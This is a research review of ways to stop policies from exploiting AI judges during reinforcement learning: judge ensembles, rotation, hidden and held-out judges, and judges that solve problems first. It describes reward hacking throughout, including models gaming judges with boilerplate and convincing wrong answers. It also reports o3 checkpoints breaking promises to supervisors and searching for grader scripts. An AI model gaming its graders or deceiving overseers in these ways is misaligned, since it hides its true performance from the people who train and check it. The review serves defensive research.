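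Retraining from the original weights on all the data avoids this problem, but each round takes more computation than the last. With 1,000 new pairs per round, four rounds process 10,000 pairs in total, counting each pair once per round, compared with 4,000 if each round used only the new pairs. Twenty rounds process 210,000 instead of 20,000.

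## Does using several judges, or rotating them, help?

Retraining a judge depends on correct labels for the policy's newest outputs. Developers who use several judges need no new labels, but they rely on the judges making different mistakes. How much protection they get also depends on how they combine the judges, and there are four main schemes:

- averaging the judges' scores
- taking the lowest score
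- requiring unanimity, so that an output earns reward only if every judge accepts it
- rotation, which means drawing one judge, or one version of a judge's prompt, at random for each call or each phase of training

### What each scheme does to a flaw

In an invented example, a policy writes 256 outputs per training step, and about five of them (2 per cent) show a flawed pattern. Two judges accept the pattern 60 per cent of the time, and a third never accepts it. The table shows the pattern's exposure, which Lyu and colleagues measure as the number of outputs with the pattern that are rewarded per step. The last column shows the exposure if all three judges accept the pattern 60 per cent of the time.

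| Scheme | Judges accept 60%, 60% and 0% | All three accept 60% |
|---|---|---|
| One of the weak judges alone | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Rotation, or averaging | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Unanimity, or lowest score | 0 | 1.1 to 3.1 |

With yes-or-no verdicts, taking the lowest score is the same as requiring every judge to accept. Averaging gives the same total reward as rotation, but in fractions. The range in the last cell depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. All three accept the pattern 22 per cent of the time (0.6³) if their mistakes are independent, but still 60 per cent of the time if their mistakes are identical.

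Rotation therefore averages the judges' flaws, while requiring unanimity removes any flaw that at least one judge lacks. In the first column, rotation cuts exposure by a third. Lyu and colleagues found that doubling exposure about halved the time before a policy exploited a pattern, so rotation should make exploitation take about 50 per cent longer to begin, but would not prevent it. If each judge accepts a fifth of ordinary outputs, the pattern's average advantage under GRPO is 0.94 with a weak judge and −0.47 with the strict one. The average across the three judges is 0.47, so training would still favour the pattern. It would stop doing so only if the strict judge did at least two thirds of the scoring.

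Requiring all the judges to agree also makes ordinary outputs less likely to earn reward, which lowers the group average that a trick has to beat. Suppose a policy solves a fifth of its problems and each judge independently accepts 80 per cent of correct solutions. All three then accept about half of the correct solutions, or about 10 per cent of all outputs. A trick that gets past all three judges 22 per cent of the time earns reward about twice as often as an ordinary attempt, so training reinforces it.

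Rotation can be worse than one good judge. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o alone accepted about 15 per cent of empty answers. Picking a judge at random from GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B would let through 54 per cent, while requiring all three to agree would let through at most 15 per cent. Averaging in a weak judge's scores carries the same risk. Adding a judge also does little if it doesn't penalise the flaw. When Hong, Kao and colleagues added an object detector to HPS, the image colours stayed over-saturated.

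### Groups of reward models

Most experiments with several judges have used ensembles, groups of reward models trained for the same task. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with five reward models instead of one. All five started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, differing only in the starting values of their output layers and the order of their training examples. In some experiments, the researchers mislabelled 25 per cent of the training pairs to imitate disagreement between people.

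The study compared three rules for combining the scores of five reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty that grows with their variance. Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples (8.4 nats), ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30 per cent with correct labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the average still led to over-optimization, but the two more cautious rules did not.

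The ensembles worked less well under reinforcement learning. Over 3,000 steps of PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization but stopped it only when the researchers added a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to stop it, which noticeably lowered the policy's final quality. Ensembles also gave a benefit beyond that of larger reward models, so a developer could use both.

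Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using real human preferences. They suspected that reward models built on one pretrained model would share its blind spots, so they pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes. The versions differed only in random seed, which also determined the sample of text each one learned from. They then fine-tuned each version five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

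These models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two from different pretraining runs scored a different response highest out of 16 more than half the time. This variety improved best-of-n selection of Reddit summaries. A larger reward model rated the chosen summary above one from the starting model 85.3 per cent of the time with a single judge, 87.3 per cent with five judges from one pretraining run, and 90 per cent with five from separate runs. In reinforcement learning, over-optimization was also least common with ensembles of separately pretrained judges.

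But all five judges still shared some flaws, and the policies exploited them:

- In chat, about half of the trained policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much more of the original post.
- A policy rewarded for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the judges in an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases similar to their training data. Far from that data, where training pushes the policy, they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Ensembles helped least on the factual accuracy task, probably because very short summaries were an easy way to get a high score from every judge.

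The two studies also differ on taking the lowest score, which worked well for Coste and colleagues but was generally inferior for Eisenstein and colleagues. This rule has a practical problem because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If one judge scores every answer to a prompt three points lower than the others do, its score will nearly always be the lowest, and the ensemble effectively relies on that one judge. Eisenstein and colleagues corrected for this by training the scores of each pair to centre on zero, so this problem does not explain their result. The studies also used different labels and reward models, and neither isolates the cause.

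*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) saves a lot of the computation needed to train five full reward models by putting several output layers on one shared model and taking the lowest of their scores. But Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that judges sharing nearly all their weights will also share many of their flaws.

### How many judges a panel is worth

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical account of the same limit. As an ensemble grows, training against its average leads towards the policy that would be best under the judges' shared view of quality, because their independent errors cancel out. If the judges share a bias, the policy learns to satisfy it, however many judges the developers add.

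Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, turn this into a measure of what a panel is worth. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them is as accurate as averaging this many judges with independent errors:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In a test with real reward models, four judges were only as useful as about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be only as useful as 1.8 independent ones. The true correlation may be somewhat lower, because the researchers measured errors against another AI judge, and they prove that random noise in a reference judge looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel.

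They also derive an upper limit on how far the average score of the selected output can exceed its true quality. For n samples and a panel worth k judges, the limit grows with √(log n / k). A panel worth 1.5 judges therefore has the same limit at 181 samples as a single judge has at 32, since 32^1.5 ≈ 181. Going from 32 to 181 samples is a moderate increase in optimization pressure, and it can cancel the whole advantage of having four judges.

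Disagreement among the judges does not reveal the part of the error they all share. If every judge overrates answers with headers by the same amount, this does not make their scores differ any more. This weakens the case for penalising disagreement, as one of Coste and colleagues' rules does, because the penalty can catch only mistakes that some of the judges avoid. To find mistakes that all the judges make, a developer needs an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings or an exact checker.

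Afrin and Shihab tested every panel that could be formed from five judges on school arithmetic. A very small model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the panel selected one. Across 120 test problems, using all five judges instead of one raised the share of correct selections by an average of 2.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the six rules they tried for combining the judges' scores was reliably better than a plain average. Selecting by the average score gave a correct answer 10.0 per cent of the time, and selecting by the lowest score did so 10.8 per cent of the time, a difference easily explained by chance. A perfect judge would have reached about 37 per cent.

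That experiment involved selection only, and its judges were not large language models with written instructions. For prompted judges, the most relevant evidence from training is Wong and colleagues' coding experiment. Most of the damage to the training judge's accuracy carried over to three judges from other developers, so adding those judges to a panel after training would have helped only modestly. Training against all four from the start might have had a different result, since the policy would have needed tricks that worked on every judge, but nobody tested this.

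### Rotation during training

There is much less evidence on rotation. Lyngkhoi and colleagues include random judge prompts in their software library as a defence against reward hacking, but do not report measuring their effect. Their main training run, on searching legal contracts, rewarded correct answers, evidence coverage and few searches, so it cannot show whether rotating prompts works.

Changing the prompt also leaves the judge's weights unchanged, and some flaws remain. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from one judge's prompt, the judge stopped accepting empty answers on school arithmetic but still accepted many on open-domain reasoning. Rotating between the two prompts would have halved how often the judge accepted empty answers on arithmetic, but hardly changed how often it did so on open-domain reasoning.

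No published experiment appears to compare rotating whole judges with training against one frozen judge at equal cost. A fair test would also need a run with each judge alone, because a rotation that included one strong judge might look effective even if that judge would have done better without the others.

The closest controlled test of rotating judges rotates the grading criteria instead. Yang and colleagues trained policies on medical and scientific questions, with and without randomly removing criteria from the rubric. GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to new questions as the gold standard. With the fixed rubric, an 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72 per cent.

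The table shows the average gold score between steps 400 and 600, after over-optimization had set in.

| Policy size and subject | Fixed rubric | About 30% of criteria removed | About 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
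| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Changing the criteria made little difference to the best score a policy reached, but it reduced the later decline. In the largest science run, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the fixed rubric and 16.4 points, about three quarters as much, with half the criteria removed. The advantage lasted when the researchers extended the 8-billion-parameter runs to two full passes over the data, which suggests that the method did more than delay the same collapse.

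The gains came mostly from criteria about substance, such as comparing findings or stating limitations. Late in training, the science policy with the fixed rubric filled its answers with repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every answer ran to the maximum length. Random removal kept the policy's outputs more varied, but at step 600 GPT-4o-mini still accepted 35 per cent of the science criteria against the stronger judge's verdict, compared with 43 per cent under the fixed rubric. Random removal could not correct GPT-4o-mini's leniency because the same judge graded every criterion.

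Yang and colleagues ran nearly every configuration only once, so chance may explain some of the gains. One of the few they repeated, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria removed, scored 26.2 in its first run, as in the table, but 23.1 in its second, which is no better than the fixed rubric. Most of the other medical gains are smaller than this 3.1-point difference. The gains of 6.4 and 7.0 points in the largest science runs are about twice as large as the difference, so chance is less likely to explain them.

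Removing similar criteria together gave scores 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than removing criteria independently in the six comparisons the researchers highlight. The largest gain again came from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, and in an earlier pair of runs independent removal scored higher. Removing 60 per cent of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none, presumably because too few remained to cover everything that makes an answer good. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated a group's answers did worse still. Yang and colleagues suspect that this focused training on the criteria the policy was already learning to exploit.

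### Compute, noise and rejected good work

Randomly removing criteria adds no judge calls, because the judge grades the whole rubric in one call. Rotating whole judges takes one call per output, the same as using a single judge. Averaging three judges takes three calls per output, or 768 per step in the invented example, and a developer could spend the same money on one larger judge instead.

When every judge must accept an output, the developer can make fewer calls by stopping at the first rejection. With three judges that each accept a fifth of the outputs, the average is between 1.24 calls per output if their verdicts are independent and 1.4 if they are identical. The reduction shrinks as the policy improves and more outputs pass, and calling the judges one after another takes longer than calling them all at once.

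Rotating judges adds noise to the reward. If the developer draws a judge separately for each output, a good answer scored by a strict judge may lose to a worse answer scored by a lenient one. Drawing one judge for all the outputs being compared avoids this.

Rotating judges in long phases carries the same risk as retraining a judge too rarely: a trick can spread to most outputs before the judge changes. If 95 per cent of outputs already use a trick, all the outputs in two thirds of groups of eight will use it. A strict judge would score every output in those groups zero, so GRPO would get no training signal from them.

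*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains AI agents to use tools safely, describes this problem for any judge that gives only two verdicts. Requiring several judges to agree makes the problem more common, because they reject more correct work. In the earlier example, a policy solves a fifth of its problems and each judge accepts 80 per cent of correct solutions. If the judges also reject every wrong solution, a single judge rejects all eight outputs in 25 per cent of groups, and three independent judges who must all agree do so in 42 per cent. These losses fall mainly on hard problems.

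*Learning When to Act or Refuse* gets a finer signal by having its judge compare every pair of outputs in a group. That takes 28 calls for a group of eight, and a panel of three judges would need 84.

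## Does hiding the judge help?

A panel can multiply the cost of judging, whereas hiding a judge is nearly free. Developers hide judges in three ways:

- A secret judge supplies the reward, but nobody tells the policy which model is grading it or what instructions that model follows.
- A selection judge supplies no reward, but its results decide which checkpoint or training method the developers keep.
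- A final judge supplies no reward, and the developers consult it once, after making every other decision.

Selection judges and final judges are both held-out judges. A secret judge is not, because the policy trains on its scores.

### Secrecy does not hide the scores

A policy trained with GRPO can still learn to exploit a judge's flaws when the judge's name and instructions are hidden, because the update needs only scores from the judge. Most of the judges in earlier sections were hidden this way, and policies exploited them anyway.

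*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* includes a stress test showing that models can learn to exploit a reward from scores alone. Models with 2 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about images, and a simple program scored their replies. It gave 5 points for one exact refusal, "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", 1 point for other replies containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a deduction for length. The 1-point reward matters because it pushes the model towards refusals, which makes it more likely to come across the exact phrase. The smallest model's reward rose under all three training algorithms tested, and in the worst runs in the study, models ended up giving almost nothing but template replies.

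Hiding the judge can still delay exploitation by making the policy less likely to use a pattern that the judge rewards. In the earlier example, the policy used a pattern in 2 per cent of its 256 outputs per step, and the judge accepted it 60 per cent of the time, so about three outputs per step were rewarded. A policy with access to the judge's instructions might use the pattern in half of its outputs, and about 77 would be rewarded. If exploitation takes off after a roughly fixed number of rewarded examples, it would take about 25 times as long to do so with the judge hidden, but it would not be prevented.

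Wahi's system for improving an agent's prompt also learned to exploit a judge. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the system began adding a boilerplate preamble full of them to every explanation. The preamble raised the scores without adding meaning or breaking any rules.

### Guessing what an unseen grader wants

A capable policy may be able to predict a judge's preferences instead of finding them by trial and error. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studies a related tendency called reward-seeking, which it defines as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that seeks the grader's approval and one that tries to help the user behave the same way whenever the grader rewards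 helpfulness.

The researchers separated the two by changing what models believed.

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, which described a world where OpenAI's automated code grader prefers one behaviour and another party prefers the opposite. The other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, EU law.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
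3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not have worked as well, because a model may recognise a test and choose whatever it thinks the testers want. The opposing party was also necessary. A model that believes only that graders like a certain coding style may adopt it because it assumes users like it too.

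Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but needed the tool to finish the job. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding finished tasks, and 9 per cent when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A second task, which gave the model a reason to falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

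The effect also appeared with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while its choices between the other parties changed much less. Training that taught models to cheat on coding tests increased the tendency further. On short Python tasks, gpt-oss-120b's beliefs about the grader shifted its coding style by 33 percentage points before this training and by 86 afterwards. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the shift grew less, from 2 to 15 points.

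These experiments gave the models their beliefs about graders, so they do not show how accurately a model can guess a real judge's preferences. The late checkpoint may already have assumed that graders reward finished tasks, since it broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that graders do so. It may instead have preferred to finish the task regardless of the grader.

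Other evidence suggests that models think about graders unprompted. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints wrote about their graders in roughly 30 per cent of transcripts. They searched for the grader or opened its script in up to a third of samples, so a grading file that the model can reach is not really secret. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

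The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the grader in the documents was an automated code grader, not an AI judge of prose. The method also needed a lot of tuning before it worked reliably. If the tendency is general, though, hiding the judge is less effective, because a policy that reasons about graders will try some tricks far more often than it would by chance. Held-out judges could also be less effective, because a policy that has learned to please any apparent grader may behave well for a judge whose scores were never used as its reward, provided it recognises the test.

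### How repeated use wears out a held-out test

Selection judges have a different problem, which statisticians studied well before anyone used language models as judges. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) examines holdouts, the data analysts set aside to check their models. A holdout gives a fair estimate the first time it is used. After that, analysts choose what to try next partly from its earlier results, and their models start to fit chance patterns in the holdout. Using a holdout to decide when to stop training is one way this happens.

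The researchers demonstrated the problem using random data. They created 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. A simulated analyst kept 500 attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, then combined them into a classifier. The classifier scored above 63 per cent on the holdout examples, although its true accuracy was 50 per cent.

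Their remedy, Thresholdout, gives the analyst only indirect access to the holdout. For each question, it compares the average on the training data with the average on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and counts one use against a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, it stops answering. The threshold is also slightly random, which prevents the analyst from working out the holdout average by asking repeatedly.

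Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer stays within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget for disagreements runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows no faster than roughly the square of that size. Quadrupling the budget therefore requires about twice as many holdout examples, while additional questions that don't reveal overfitting require almost none.

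*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies the same problem in machine learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. An entrant can cheat using only these scores, by submitting sets of random answers, keeping those that score above 50 per cent, and taking a majority vote among them. Each kept set is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels, a rough calculation suggests that 1,000 random entries would yield a final score of about 61 per cent without the entrant learning anything about the task.

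The Ladder algorithm announces a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.01, a score between 0 and 1 can improve at most about 100 times, so entrants learn little even from thousands of entries. For k entries and n test examples, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack produces error that grows with √(k/n). Going from 100 to 10,000 entries multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's error by 10, but the upper limit on the Ladder's error by only about 1.26.

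Reusing a test does not always cause much harm. In a real contest with 1,785 valid entries, Blum and Hardt found little overfitting, and the Ladder gave almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. They suggest that people who act only on clear improvements are already following something like the Ladder. But separate users add to the problem. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. Ten teams at one company, each keeping its own record against the same test, would increase that number in a similar way.

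### What carries over to judges

Thresholdout and the Ladder protect against luck in the choice of test examples. If an AI judge supplies the scores, these methods guarantee that the judge would give about the same average on new prompts from the same source, but that average includes the judge's bias. In Su's formatting case, the test questions were new but the judge was the same, so the score rose sharply without any gain in correctness.

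Picking the highest-scoring policy can exploit this bias even with unlimited prompts. Suppose a developer trains 20 policies, and that true quality and the judge's bias are independent, normally distributed and equally variable across them. On average, the top scorer will appear about 2.6 standard deviations of true quality better than the typical policy, but only half of that lead will be real. Testing it on fresh prompts with the same judge would give the same inflated score.

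Thresholdout's practice of releasing little information does carry over to AI judges. A developer could have the training judge's average score compared automatically with the held-out judge's, and see the held-out average only when the training judge's is much higher. Thresholdout's proof allows this because the estimate checked against the holdout can come from any source, and a one-sided version raises an alarm only when that estimate is too high. The developer would learn about the held-out judge's preferences mainly when something had gone wrong. Nobody appears to have tried this with AI judges, and it would still miss any bias that the two judges share.

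### Held-out checks that exposed hacking

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained policies to operate a computer through its screen, for example to change browser settings or edit slides. The reward in each run came from one of three AI judges or from a rule-based program that inspected the result of each task. In every run, the researchers also recorded the program's verdict on every output throughout training. The table shows the changes over 75 steps of GRPO for a policy with 8 billion parameters, in percentage points averaged over three kinds of task.

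| Source of reward | Rise in its own pass rate | Rise in rule-based pass rate | Rise the rules did not confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

CUAJudge's pass rate was 7.4 percentage points below that of the rules at the start of training and 17.7 points above it by the end. Judged by CUAJudge's pass rate alone, this run would have looked like the most successful of the four. But the policy trained on CUAJudge averaged 25.1 per cent on test tasks, compared with 30.2 per cent for the policy trained on the rules and 31.6 per cent for the one trained on SeekJudge.

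A small unconfirmed rise does not prove that a judge is useful. OS-Themis had the smallest such rise of the three judges, but the policy trained against it averaged only 25.6 per cent on the test tasks. OS-Themis stayed much stricter than the rules throughout, so it probably withheld reward from much correct work.

The rules' verdicts are also sometimes wrong. On about 1,000 recorded attempts from another benchmark, they differed from a strong AI judge's verdicts 71 times. A person who did not know which verdict was which agreed with the judge in 48 of those cases. Errors at that rate, about 5 per cent of all attempts, could explain an unconfirmed rise of 3 or 4 points, but hardly one of 25.

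SeekJudge also had an advantage in this comparison. Wan and colleagues had fitted the last stage of its scoring to about 1,000 outputs labelled by the same rules, so the check was not fully independent of the judge. In one setting, they repeated the training with a version fitted to other data. Test success was 36.5 per cent, compared with 38.8 per cent for the original version and 30.4 per cent for the rule-based reward. SeekJudge was therefore useful without those labels, although they may partly explain its small gap.

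The main experiments in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* used an AI judge as the held-out check. Policies were given an image and a question, and had to answer harmless requests and refuse dangerous ones. One reward depended only on whether the policy refused, and was higher for refusing borderline requests than for answering them. Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model that gave no reward in these runs, classed 42.6 per cent of the smallest policy's replies as reward hacking, and 48.1 per cent when the data included borderline cases. It also scored the policy's replies to clear-cut requests about one point lower, on a ten-point scale, than the same model's replies before reinforcement learning.

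The researchers also looked separately at replies that earned more reward than the starting model's reply to the same prompt. In several runs, hacking was more common among these than among all replies, which suggests that training created the failures rather than just preserving old ones. Developers who can run only a limited number of held-out checks could use the same comparison to decide which outputs to examine.

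This was a fairly easy test for a held-out judge. The reward came from a simple program whose flaw led to needless refusals, and the judge saw the risk label and a reference answer. Nobody compared the judge's verdicts with human ratings on a large scale, and the paper warns that the hacking rates may reflect the judge's biases.

In a further experiment on reading charts, the same large model supplied part of the reward and measured the hacking rate, which fell from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. The paper attributes the drop to more reliable checking of visual evidence. But the judge was no longer held out, so the policy may partly have learned to produce outputs that this judge scores well.

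### Detection, prevention and shared flaws

In the CUAJudge run, the rule-based program assessed every training output, but the updates used only CUAJudge's scores, so unconfirmed approvals still accumulated. A held-out judge's warning helps prevent exploitation only when a developer acts on it by stopping the run, returning to an earlier checkpoint or repairing the training judge. Each such decision also makes the held-out judge less independent of training.

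A final judge avoids that problem. Competitions often work this way, using one part of the hidden data for public scores and another for the final ranking. In Blum and Hardt's simulated attack, the cheating entry scored about 50 per cent, as it should have, on the labels that had played no part in the feedback. But a final judge's verdict comes too late to guide training. If developers retrain because they dislike the result and then use the same judge again, it becomes a selection judge.

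Even a judge consulted only once can share the training judge's flaw, as GPT-4.1 did when it gave high marks to a policy that had learned to deceive a different judge. The flaws need only partly overlap for the gap between the two judges' pass rates to hide most of the problem. If a trick gets the training judge to accept 30 per cent of a policy's outputs that it would otherwise reject, and also works on a held-out judge for four fifths of those outputs, the training judge's pass rate rises by 30 points and the held-out judge's by 24. The gap is then only 6 points, not much more than SeekJudge's 4.2. A small gap is therefore reassuring only if the held-out check is likely to make different mistakes from the training judge. Exact rules or human readers are more likely to do so than another language model.

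## Does it help if the judge works out its own answer first?

A check is most useful when its mistakes differ from the training judge's. Zhou argues that developers can get such a check from the training judge itself by making it commit to its own answer before it uses the policy's. Most of the evidence comes from school arithmetic, where the final number can be checked exactly.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

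Zhou's main experiment used self-play, in which one model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, both wrote the answers and judged them. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 problems, then scored them without seeing a reference answer. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model to favour the accepted ones, using direct preference optimization.

To leave room for mistakes, Zhou switched off the policy's reasoning mode and made it answer in a short fixed format. This held accuracy at about 20 per cent, compared with 76 to 88 per cent on similar problems for policies that could reason at length. Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 new problems rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed about the same. The wrong answers that the judge passed were tidy and shorter than before, but contained arithmetic errors.

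Since the judge and the policy were the same model, the judge might have become more lenient. To test this, Zhou froze the original judge and had it grade wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65 per cent of the earlier ones and 89 per cent of the later ones, so the answers had become more convincing. When Zhou used an exact check as the reward instead, the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points.

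### From pass rate to false-positive rate

The gap between the pass rate and accuracy depends on two kinds of error. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate and m the share of correct answers it rejects. The judge passes the correct answers it recognises and the wrong answers it fails to catch:

pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap:

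gap = (1 − a)f − a·m

If accuracy a is 0.20, the pass rate is 0.94 and the judge rejects no correct answers, then 0.94 = 0.20 + 0.80f, where f is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts. This makes f about 0.92 and the gap between pass rate and accuracy 0.74. Since f cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − a, which is 0.80 here. In the run that Zhou breaks down in detail, the judge accepted 90.6 per cent of wrong answers and 96.5 per cent of correct ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished between them.

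By the same formula, a bad judge can look good when the policy rarely makes mistakes. In a run with reasoning switched on, the policy started at 84 per cent accuracy. The gap after training was only 9 percentage points, even though the judge accepted 54 per cent of wrong answers.

### Other judges and a strict panel

Zhou then had other judges grade the same policy's answers, without further training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one run.

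| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The panel's final rate was higher in the other runs, averaging 65 per cent over three. In the run shown, the panel was barely stricter than Llama alone. Zhou attributes this to a blind spot the judges share, but most of the panel's failure came from how many wrong answers each judge accepted on its own. Even if the three judges' mistakes had been independent, the panel would have accepted 47 per cent of wrong answers (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918).

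Wong and colleagues tested their coding policy on several judges but trained it against only one. Zhou also trained a policy against the whole panel, rewarding an answer only if all three judges accepted it. The panel's false-positive rate rose from 41 to 73 per cent. The rate also rose, from 56 to 85 per cent, for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge that was not used to set the reward. That judge is from the same model family as one of the panel's members, so a less closely related judge might have done better.

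### Committing to an answer

Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself and reject the policy's answer if unsure, but it still accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write "My answer:" and a final answer before comparing, and counted the policy's answer as correct only if the two matched. The judge could still see the policy's solution, but it now accepted only 1.2 per cent of wrong answers, or about one in a sample of 128 problems. When the policy's solution was hidden, the judge accepted about 1 per cent of wrong answers on the full test set and still accepted 97 per cent of correct ones.

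This judge solved 93 per cent of the problems, so its false-positive rate would have been at most 7 per cent if it had answered independently. The judge that was only told to solve the problem had a rate ten times as high, so the policy's answer was influencing its verdict. Developers can use the same comparison to test any judge that is supposed to work independently.

Zhou also trained against the version that hides the policy's solution. Over three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, though with a sample that size the true acceptance rate could be as high as 1 per cent. The remedy prevented reward hacking, but the policy's accuracy at arithmetic hardly changed.

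These runs were short, with two rounds of 128 problems each. The best reason to expect the protection to last is that a policy cannot influence the judge's answer if the judge writes it without seeing the policy's work. That reason does not apply when the judge can see the solution while working out its answer, because the policy might learn to write solutions that lead the judge to the same wrong answer.

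Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model as both policy and judge. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose but accuracy did not. This did not happen in any of the three runs where a Qwen model solved the problems independently. One of those three was a weak test, because the ordinary judge had not been exploited with the same random seed either.

### What else changed

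The judges that committed to an answer may also have had more room to reason. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the independent solver could write up to 2,048 and had its reasoning mode switched on. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra computation.

The output format may also explain why telling the judge to solve the problem failed. The ordinary prompt asked only for a short structured record, with the score first and the explanation last. Zhou appears to have added the new instruction to this prompt, which would have left the judge nowhere to write a solution before giving its score.

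Wahi found that a code judge agreed with reference scores more often when it had to give its reasons before its score. Four rounds of rewriting the judge's instructions had lowered agreement from 46.3 to 42.6 per cent, and requiring reasons first then raised it to 51.9 per cent. The test covered only 54 code repositories, so the rise was from 23 matching scores to 28, and a model had supplied 39 of the reference scores.

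Other evidence also suggests that instructions alone are not enough. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), a study of AI systems that monitor cryptocurrency transactions, cites research in which a number in the prompt biased models' answers even when the prompt included an instruction to ignore it. The study therefore changes the structure of its system instead of the prompt.

Gathering independent evidence may not be enough either, if the judge still decides the verdict. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with access to a database confirmed that all 200 rows had been moved correctly. But its prompt also included a false warning from a supposed expert, and the judge failed the run with a score of 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the warning. Zhou's method avoids this problem because the judge supplies only an answer, and the verdict depends on whether the two answers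 match.

### Where the method works

Zhou's method in effect uses the judge to write an answer key. If developers already know the answers, a rule-based checker like Cooper's needs less compute. The method is most useful when the answers are unknown but easy to compare, and the judge can find them. When the policy's solution is hidden from the judge, the judge needs to solve each problem only once, and developers can reuse its answer throughout training.

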